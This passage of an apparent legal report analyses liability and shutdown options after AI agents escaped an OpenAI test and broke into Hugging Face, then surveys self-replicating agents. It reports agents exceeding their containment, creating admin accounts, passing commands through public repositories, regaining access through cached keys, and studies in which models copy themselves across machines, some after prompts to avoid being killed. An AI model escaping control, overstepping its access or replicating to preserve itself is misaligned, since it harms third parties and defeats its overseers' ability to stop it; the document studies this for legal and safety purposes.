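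Schneier asks how the Hugging Face incident differs from the Morris worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". A reader commented on his post that prosecutors had proved intent against Morris, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. The reader's argument is stronger. Morris deliberately released his worm on a live network to enter computers whose owners had not agreed, so it did not escape. He misjudged only how fast it would spread. OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test environment and tried to keep them there, but did so badly.

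A closer parallel would be a case in which Morris had tested the worm on a few laboratory machines and overlooked a cable connecting them to the campus network. The damage could have been just as great, but he would not have intended to access anyone else's computer, so the jury would have had no basis for convicting him under the 1991 ruling.

*Morris* would still help a prosecutor against someone who deliberately sends an agent into one company's network, where it causes far more damage than planned. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case about a remote software update that accidentally damaged cars. The court let the claim proceed because the owner had adequately alleged that the access was intentional. Porsche, like Morris, was accused of choosing to enter the machines, but OpenAI's staff are not known to have chosen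 to do so.

The comparison would be much closer if someone at OpenAI knew that the agents were entering outside systems and let them continue. Responders found on 5 July that agents controlled the internal package service, and testing resumed two days later. American courts can also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. The outcome could therefore depend on a few internal messages from June and July.

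### Safeguards switched off for testing

Cohen and colleagues set out the main argument for prosecuting a developer. A prosecutor could say that the developer recklessly disregarded a known risk by testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the offence they rely on also requires intentional access, which recklessness about damage does not establish.

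Whether OpenAI was reckless is also open to dispute. Above the Law compares the test to a car crash test in which removing the brakes is part of the experiment, and OpenAI did try to contain the agents. However, it would be odd for OpenAI to argue that it had no idea the agents could do what they did, when the experiment was designed to find out whether they could. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June make that defence harder to accept.

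Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and the containment they relied on. These records would help a company that took sensible precautions, but they would be some of the best evidence of recklessness against a company that identified a serious risk and went ahead without such precautions.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks repeated incidents may now be enough to prove knowledge, because only the first company could say it did not know that its agents might do this. But knowing that a break-in will probably happen at some point differs from knowing about a particular one. At the rate Anthropic first found in its own tests, a programme of 200,000 runs would be almost certain to produce at least one break-in. A company that builds skyscrapers can be almost as sure that a worker will eventually die on one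 of its sites, but courts do not usually treat it as having knowingly killed that worker.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, also doubted that prosecutors could prove intent.

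President Trump had made AI-related hacking a priority before the attack. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the Act against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal or unlawful purpose. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors take first, but it cannot remove an element that Congress put in the offence. The wording also fits a criminal who uses an agent as a tool much better than a laboratory that loses control of one. No federal prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or its staff.

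### Charges after two driverless-car accidents

Prosecutors have more experience with self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

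The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and supervised its safety drivers poorly. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging the company.

A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The case against her was much easier to prove than one against Uber, because she had one clear duty and a camera inside the car had recorded her neglecting it. Uber's failings came from decisions by many people over several months. Britain's immunity for users-in-charge would not protect a safety driver like Vasquez, because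 her job was to monitor the car.

After the 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco, prosecutors charged the company over its report to the federal vehicle-safety regulator, not over the accident itself. The report described the collision but left out that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which meant prosecutors would drop the charge if the company kept to the terms for that period.

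People had written the report and knew about the dragging, so the software's state of mind did not matter. A duty to report accidents can therefore support a workable criminal case even if the accident itself cannot. Few such duties cover AI agents, so a developer that kept quiet about a break-in might not have made a false report to anyone.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Public authorities can also bring civil suits. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring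 the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive.

The second claim is for public nuisance, an interference with a right that a community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a town's air. Its use against technology is less certain. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's servers are private property and not a public right. The state could reply that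 further escapes threaten any computer connected to the internet.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total does not show how serious the incidents were, since a loss of control could mean anything from an agent briefly reaching the internet to one breaking into a company.

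No court has ruled on these allegations, but some have independent support. OpenAI's own report describes the early warnings, and the outside investigators found that about 700 agents joined the attack. The claims that OpenAI misled the public and put growth ahead of safety are still disputed. The basic chronology is also unclear. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's report, its staff found the stolen credentials themselves and warned Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of the escape. Evidence that OpenAI knowingly ignored them would be much more useful to a criminal prosecutor than evidence that it missed them, which might show carelessness.

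OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

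California wants court orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from those practices. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the civil penalty would be $2,500 per violation against each defendant found responsible, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation.

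| If each of these were one violation | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Recovered actions in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californians who saw a misleading safety statement (invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first total would be trivial for OpenAI. In deception cases, California courts have often based the number of violations on how many people a misleading statement reached, so OpenAI could owe far more for any misleading statements to its users than for its agents' actions. A judge can set a lower penalty, and a total in the billions seems unlikely.

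Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private New York non-profit, had already filed a narrower lawsuit on 29 September. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but not damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's anti-hacking statute, enforced through the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

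The group has two problems that the state can avoid. First, it has to show that the attack cost it money or property, and it says it had to divert staff and funds to deal with the incident. Second, the anti-hacking statute generally requires knowing access. The group cites AB 316, which stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but barring that defense does not prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

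### Investigations in other states

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer protection law. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Marshall alleged a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Consumer law fits the case slightly awkwardly, because Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. Alabama might have to argue, as California does, that OpenAI misled people who use its products.

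Delaware's Department of Justice has also served an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). The state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier, after the company made safety commitments. Delaware can therefore ask whether OpenAI's directors kept those commitments, as well as whether its customers were misled. A subpoena only demands information, and neither state has announced a finding against OpenAI over the attack.

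Florida's Attorney General opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between its chatbot, ChatGPT, and Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. None of these three requires proof that OpenAI intended anyone to be hurt, whereas a charge of helping to commit murder normally would.

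## Stopping a system that is causing harm

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A lawsuit may prevent another attack, but the victim of an ongoing one needs someone who can stop the system within hours. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Who | What they can do | How fast | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Switch the system off | Minutes, once it knows | It may not know |
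| Victim | Block access to its own computers | Minutes to days | It has little power over anyone else's |
| Hosting provider | Suspend a customer's machine or account | Minutes to days after a complaint | It sees little of what customers run |
| Civil court | Order someone to stop, or hand over a domain | Hours to weeks | Somebody must be there to obey |
| Regulator | Suspend a permit, or withdraw or recall a product | Days to months | The system must be one it regulates |
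| Police | Seize machines, or remove code under a warrant | Days to months | They need a suspected crime and a known target |

### The operator and the hosting provider

The operator has the simplest remedy, which is to shut the system down, but it has to notice the problem and find every copy. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows how long this can take. The alert that started OpenAI's response came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents were using as message boards. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, and on 25 July they stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. They then found another version from the same family still in light use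 and shut it down on 29 July.

Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code from the earlier agents in a shared cache and used them to regain administrator access. An operator therefore has to clean its storage and replace its keys as well as stop the agents.

If the agent runs on rented computers, the hosting provider can usually suspend the account under its contract with the customer. Hugging Face reported that the intruder in July used many short-lived machines and a command channel that kept moving between public services, so suspending accounts would have had limited effect. Suspension can also cut off an innocent customer whose machine the agent has taken over, and the machine's logs may be lost unless the provider copies it first.

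### How far a victim may go

Hugging Face was free to repair its own systems. The legal difficulty starts when a victim accesses someone else's computer. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for American companies: defending your own network is generally lawful, and going beyond it is risky. A company may plant a decoy file that reports who opens it on the company's network. If the file keeps reporting after a thief has copied it elsewhere, the company might be violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin calls such beacons a "grayer area" and says they carry more legal risk if they cause damage. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief takes a stricter view, arguing that a hospital's security chief who reaches "one hop downstream" to interrupt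 a data theft commits a federal crime.

Attackers often work from other victims' machines, which helps justify the rule against hacking back, even if it seems harsh. Aspen Digital warns that a counterattack can provoke retaliation and damage connected systems that had no part in the attack. Congress has twice declined to let companies hack back. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* attributes this to concerns about misidentified attackers, foreign policy and immunity.

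Hugging Face's retrieval of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's machine is a good test of the rule. If nobody had given permission, the result would depend largely on how Hugging Face's staff got in.

Hugging Face might have used the same endpoint as the agents. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, who said the customer had published an endpoint that let "anyone on the internet" run code there. Hugging Face could argue that nobody needs permission to use an endpoint open to everyone. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives this some support, because under it access depends on whether the gates to a computer are up or down. But *Morris* supports the opposite conclusion. The court there treated the use of a program for something other than its intended function as unauthorised, and the customer presumably did not intend strangers to collect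 logs from its machine. The argument that open endpoints require no permission would also help OpenAI, whose agents used the same endpoint before taking full control of the customer's container.

A lawsuit against Hugging Face still seems unlikely, because copying some logs probably did not cost the customer the $5,000 that most such claims require. Schneier on Security's *On Hacking Back* (2025) recommends that private parties use such in-between measures only with permission from the police or a court. That is sensible advice, but Hugging Face had little time to get permission, since the intruder arrived on a Saturday and was gone by Monday.

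In August 2026 President Trump created a narrow exception that lets vetted American companies spy on or disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf (The White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Federal officials must approve each operation in writing and can require the company to post a bond of at least $1 million. A company that finds it has hit an American person or computer by mistake must stop and report it.

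The exception would not have covered a counterattack on OpenAI, which is neither foreign nor a criminal group. But in mid-July Hugging Face did not know who its intruder was, and a contractor acting on a confident guess could have attacked the wrong target. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) adds that contractors may face lawsuits at home, because it is unclear whether the hacking statute's exemption for law enforcement covers them. They may also face prosecution abroad, where an American contract gives them no immunity.

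### Suspending permits and recalling products

A regulator can act fastest when the system needs a permit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, eleven days after receiving the full video of the San Francisco accident. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The department did not need a court order or a ruling on who had caused the accident. Two days later Cruise also paused its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where the department had no authority.

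Regulators usually need longer to stop a system when there is no permit they can suspend. If a manufacturer refuses to recall a car, the federal vehicle-safety regulator has to investigate, announce an initial decision, hear the company's objections and issue a final order, which it may have to defend in court. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before the regulator issues a final order.

The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure for AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a national authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's requirements, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. EU law gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the order is issued, unless the case is urgent. If the company does not comply with the order,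 the authority must restrict the system, and other member states then have three months to object. *Article 82* (AI Act Service Desk) also requires action against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

None of this fits the wholesaler's invoice agent well. The agent is not a high-risk system, so few requirements apply to it, and corrupted accounts do not threaten anyone's health or safety. Withdrawing it from the market would only stop new sales, so the software company would have to disable the wholesaler's copy to stop the harm. That is easy if the agent runs on the company's servers, but may be impossible if the wholesaler has installed it locally.

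The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when the unit using them had 36 people, according to The Next Web. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets it "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (both articles are published by the AI Act Service Desk). A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission cannot switch the model off, and a company might decide that paying the fine is cheaper than complying.

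### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these powers assume that a company is selling a system or running it in public. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such models.

The Act arguably covers them, because a company can put an AI system into service by using it itself, and because the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output. But it exempts systems made solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. The testing exemption looks like the bigger obstacle in OpenAI's case. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI lost the exemption when its agents reached the internet. OpenAI would reply that it never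 meant to test them there.

As with incident reports, the special duties for the most capable general-purpose models may not apply to a model that was never on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case in which OpenAI filed a report after outside researchers found that agents had taken over a German wiki. The filing does not settle whether the Commission could have made OpenAI stop.

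California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But it relies on financial penalties and does not let an official order a shutdown. This gap is one reason for bills in Congress that would let a regulator block dangerous models.

For now, courts have the clearest power over an internal model. A judge with authority over the company can order it to stop a test whether or not the model is for sale, and both Californian lawsuits against OpenAI ask for court orders. In an emergency, an American federal judge can grant a temporary order within hours, even without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the applicant must show a good case and a threat of harm that money could not repair. Hugging Face could not have obtained such an order against OpenAI during the attack because it did not know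 that OpenAI was involved.

### Removing malicious code from private computers

American courts can let the FBI delete malicious software from people's computers without first asking the owners. Until 2016, a federal judge could generally authorise searches only in their own district. A change that year to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows one judge to approve remote searches and seizures across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts.

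The FBI used this power against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had installed on computers around the world to steal information. One version spread through USB drives. Each infected computer kept contacting a server at an internet address written into the program. The hackers had given up the address, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took it over for $7. Sekoia also found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself.

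French police and Sekoia worked out how to send that command from the server, and the FBI tested it to make sure it removed PlugX and left everything else alone. In August 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants. The server could then send the delete command to any infected computer in the United States that contacted it. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It asked internet providers to notify the owners, many of whom would have learned of the infection and the removal at the same time.

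The FBI deleted a Chinese spying program from thousands of machines without giving their owners a chance to object, and it relied on a warrant to "seize" data, which is an odd basis for deleting it. But leaving the program in place would have been worse, and the FBI's command did very little besides delete it. That defence depends on knowing exactly what the command will do.

An AI agent might have none of the features that made this operation possible. PlugX had a fixed address, an off switch and a known signature, meaning recognisable code that was the same on each machine. An agent can write different code for each computer it enters and pass its instructions through ordinary websites. To find it, the FBI might have to search private computers much more widely, which a judge should be reluctant to allow.

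Unlike PlugX, agents need a large model to keep working. If the model runs on its developer's computers, as it did in July, the developer can stop every agent at once. The developer could not stop agents this way if they could run their own copies of a model elsewhere.

The warrant also depends on a suspected crime. While Hugging Face's intruder was unknown, a judge would have had good reason to suspect one. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If an escape is an accident and therefore not a hacking offence, the legal basis for a warrant weakens as the police learn more, even though the code is just as dangerous.

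### Taking over domains and servers

Private companies can get similar help from the civil courts. Typically, a company sues unnamed defendants in secret and gives the judge a list of the internet domains or addresses that the defendants use to control infected machines. The judge orders the businesses that manage the domains to transfer them to the company, or orders hosting companies to disconnect the servers. Infected machines that look for instructions at a transferred domain then reach the company instead of the defendants.

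Raghavan and colleagues describe how Microsoft obtained an emergency order in 2020 against Trickbot, a network of infected computers. Microsoft relied on copyright, trademark and other claims, including harm to its customers. In 2026, Google used court orders to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large network that routed traffic through people's home internet connections. The wholesaler's customer would find it harder to get such an order, because it has neither Microsoft's investigators nor a trademark that the agent has misused.

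Within days of losing their servers, Trickbot's operators tried to bring 59 new ones online, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of them. An agent able to open accounts by itself could replace disabled servers much faster. In July, OpenAI's agents also passed commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face, and no judge would have handed over Hugging Face's entire domain to stop them.

### Bringing down a drone

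Someone who sees a dangerous drone overhead has few legal ways to stop it. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and deliberately destroying one is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Jamming its radio signals is also illegal. In June 2024 a Florida man shot at a Walmart delivery drone near his home. Police arrested him, and he later agreed to pay Walmart $5,000.

For years only the federal departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had clear authority to seize or destroy threatening drones, so police guarding a football stadium had to rely on federal officers. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extends this authority to state and local police and prison services, whose officers must complete federal training and use approved equipment. Private security guards and homeowners still don't have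 it.

In the United Kingdom, a 2021 statute lets police who suspect an offence order a pilot to land a drone. Police generally need a senior officer's authorisation under the Police Act 1997 to jam or take over a drone. The government's Armed Forces Bill, introduced in January 2026, proposed letting authorised defence staff disable drones that threaten military sites.

British law gives bystanders somewhat more protection in an emergency, because anyone may use reasonable force to prevent a crime or defend another person. A steward who knocks down a drone as it dives at spectators would probably have a defence to a charge of criminal damage, but a neighbour who shoots one down because it is filming the garden probably would not.

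Autonomy makes some of these powers less useful. An order to land achieves nothing if nobody is flying the drone, and jamming the control link may not stop a drone that follows a stored route. Police may then have to use a net or a projectile, which is riskier for people below. Delivery robots are easier to stop because a passer-by can often press an emergency button.

### When the machine is in another country

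If software agents attack an American company from rented computers in another country, the FBI has no authority to enter the data centre, and an American judge's warrant has no force there. The FBI normally has to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence or seize property under its own law. The attack on Hugging Face took less than a week, but a White House review group found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to deal with such requests from other countries.

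The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, offers a faster route. It has around 80 members, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China or Russia. Each member has a 24-hour contact point. One member can ask another to preserve computer data immediately, for at least 60 days, while the formal request follows. Members must also be able to remove data from computers on their territory or make it inaccessible, and can ask one another to use this power. Doing so could stop an agent, although the treaty makes it easier to preserve evidence than to shut down a machine.

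The Convention's hacking offences require intent, so an agent's accidental escape may not be a crime under them. A country can often refuse formal assistance if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The Convention mostly removes this ground for refusing requests to preserve data, but not for refusing to hand the data over, so investigators might get the logs of an accidental attack preserved and then be denied access to them.

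The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually bring in more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the EU signed there, but the United States did not. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and no country had ratified it by then. The UN's earlier treaties on organised crime and corruption took two to three years to get enough ratifications, so a reasonable guess is that this one will get there in late 2027 or 2028. Human rights groups object that governments could use the convention to obtain evidence against dissidents and journalists.

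Countries can cooperate more quickly when each deals with the machines in its own territory. In the PlugX case, the server was under French control, the FBI removed the malware from American computers, and other governments decided whether to allow its removal from computers in their countries.

### When a government answers for an attack

Schneier predicts that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, the result would have been "an international crisis". He is probably right about the politics, but China would not be legally responsible just because the company was Chinese.

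The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state answers for its own officials and agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the contra rebels in Nicaragua, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them, because it had not controlled the particular operations. A victim would struggle to prove that a government controlled an autonomous agent's attack when even the agent's developer had not ordered it.

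A state may also be responsible for failing to act, under a principle called due diligence. The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships, even though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

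Governments disagree about whether international law requires a state to act against harmful computer operations launched from its territory. France and Germany accept this duty, while the United Kingdom and the United States doubt that a specific rule exists. Even under the French and German view, the United States would probably not have been responsible if Hugging Face's servers had been in Paris, because there is no sign that American officials knew about the attack before it ended. It could have been responsible if France had warned those officials while the agents were still active and they had done nothing.

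Attribution would be much easier for a test by the UK AI Security Institute, because the Institute is part of the government, and a state answers for its agencies even when they exceed their instructions. If the malicious code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted during the Institute's test had damaged a project abroad, Britain could not have dismissed the submission as private conduct, but it could still have argued that the damage broke no international rule. The British government has long denied that a cyber operation violates international law simply by interfering with computers in another country. France disagrees.

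## Self-replicating agents with no operator in reach

A company or government agency is usually behind an attack on another country's computers. But a self-replicating agent, which can set up working copies of itself on other computers, might eventually operate without any person or organization behind it.

A complete copy of an agent includes the model's parameters, the program that connects the model to its tools, and the agent's instructions. An agent that copies only the program and instructions still depends on whoever runs the model. If it also copies the parameters, the copies need only computers and electricity.

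How the copies came about matters legally. An operator may have ordered them, as a criminal might to spread through a hospital's network. An agent may have copied itself against its operator's instructions. Or the operator may have died or disappeared while the copies kept running. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death.

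### What tests have shown

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released RepliBench, an early set of tests that measured separate skills an agent would need to replicate, such as passing identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate or would try to.

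Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) have since tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a test machine and set up a working model there. The target was deliberately easy, with one common weakness and no other defences. An attempt counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Agent | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
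|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model | 6% | 6% |

The two Claude models and GPT-5.4 could not access their own parameters, so they copied one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The most successful agent in the table therefore did not replicate itself. Refusals strongly affected some models' results, but AISI warns that people can cheaply train an open-weight model not to refuse. Much stronger models have come out since, so the same targets would probably be easier now.

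In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to an agent on a machine in Canada. It installed a copy of itself in the United States, which installed another in Finland, which installed another in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had set up the machines for the experiment, which they then ended.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 seven-day runs of an agent on an isolated network of 33 machines with weaknesses common in real companies. The agent copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, or 62% of the network, and the longest chain of copies had seven generations. On machines too weak to run the model, it used computing power from stronger machines it had already taken over. Switching off a strong machine could therefore affect several copies, but no single machine controlled all the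 others.

Copies of an agent may not need powerful computers. In experiments at Anthropic, described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split one model across 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model ran, but produced less than half a token per second.

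In a separate test, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 set up working models on all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*, explains that GLM-5.2 stayed on an outside server and installed a different, smaller model, and that the devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small models that can spread by themselves could follow soon after. Their warning is reasonable, but it extrapolates from a test that left out most of the difficulty of breaking in.

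Kimwolf, an ordinary malicious program, has already infected more than two million such devices, mostly TV boxes. This supports the view in Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that the threat is less novel than it seems. Stanciuc reports that the infected devices together would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Copying that nobody ordered

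In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the agent to make copies, so the results mostly concern what a criminal could order an agent to do. There is less evidence about agents that copy themselves without being told to. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues, in which 11 of 32 models replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", though that instruction comes close to asking for a copy. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers.

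There appears to be no documented case of a model copying its own parameters onto strangers' computers outside a test. The models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's own computers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR does not claim that they did so.

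An agent without an operator would also have to steal computing power or pay for it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents earn cryptocurrency and use it to buy computing power and electricity directly from suppliers, with no person holding the account. This is only a design, but a small experiment called Spore.fun has tried part of the idea. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how the experiment's agents issued digital tokens to raise money for their own computing and created modified successors. People had built the platform and bought the tokens, so a victim could still have looked for a person to hold responsible.

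### Forty copies in six countries

Suppose someone using a false name gives an open-weight model $30,000 in cryptocurrency, tells it to make money and keep running, and disappears. A few months later there are 40 copies in six countries. The agent has rented machines for 28 of them and broken into other people's computers to run the other 12. One copy deletes the patient records of a dental practice in Leeds to free up storage, and rebuilding them costs £90,000.

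The practice's position would be much better if it could find an operator, even one that never wanted the copies.

| Task | Operator ordered the copying | Agent copied itself against instructions | Operator has vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Possible unless the operator hides well | Often possible from the operator's logs | Possible for the copies, perhaps not for the creator |
| Duty of care | Strong argument | Good argument if copying was foreseeable | Strong against the creator, weak against others |
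| Causation | Any copy will do | Any copy will do | Must identify the copy when suing a host |
| Criminal intent | Usually present | Usually missing | Depends on the original instructions |
| Shutdown | Operator can help, or a court can compel it | Operator will probably help | One host at a time |
| Compensation | Depends on the operator's assets | Good if the operator is a large company | Whatever is in the wallet |

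The practice's records lead investigators to a Dutch hosting company, whose customer gave a false name and paid in cryptocurrency. Investigators can trace the payments back through the public blockchain. If the first $30,000 came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, they may be able to identify the creator. Otherwise, they probably can't trace the money any further.

The lawsuit can continue without the defendant's name. English courts allow claims against "persons unknown", and in 2022 courts in London and New York let claimants deliver legal papers by sending a digital token to a defendant's crypto wallet. The practice could therefore win a judgment against the agent's unknown creator, but it would still need to find assets to enforce the judgment against.

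The creator is the obvious defendant in a claim for breach of a duty of care, because anyone who releases an agent with money and an instruction to keep running should expect it to harm somebody. If the creator is absent, the practice might consider suing the model's developer, the hosting companies or the owners of the 12 other computers.

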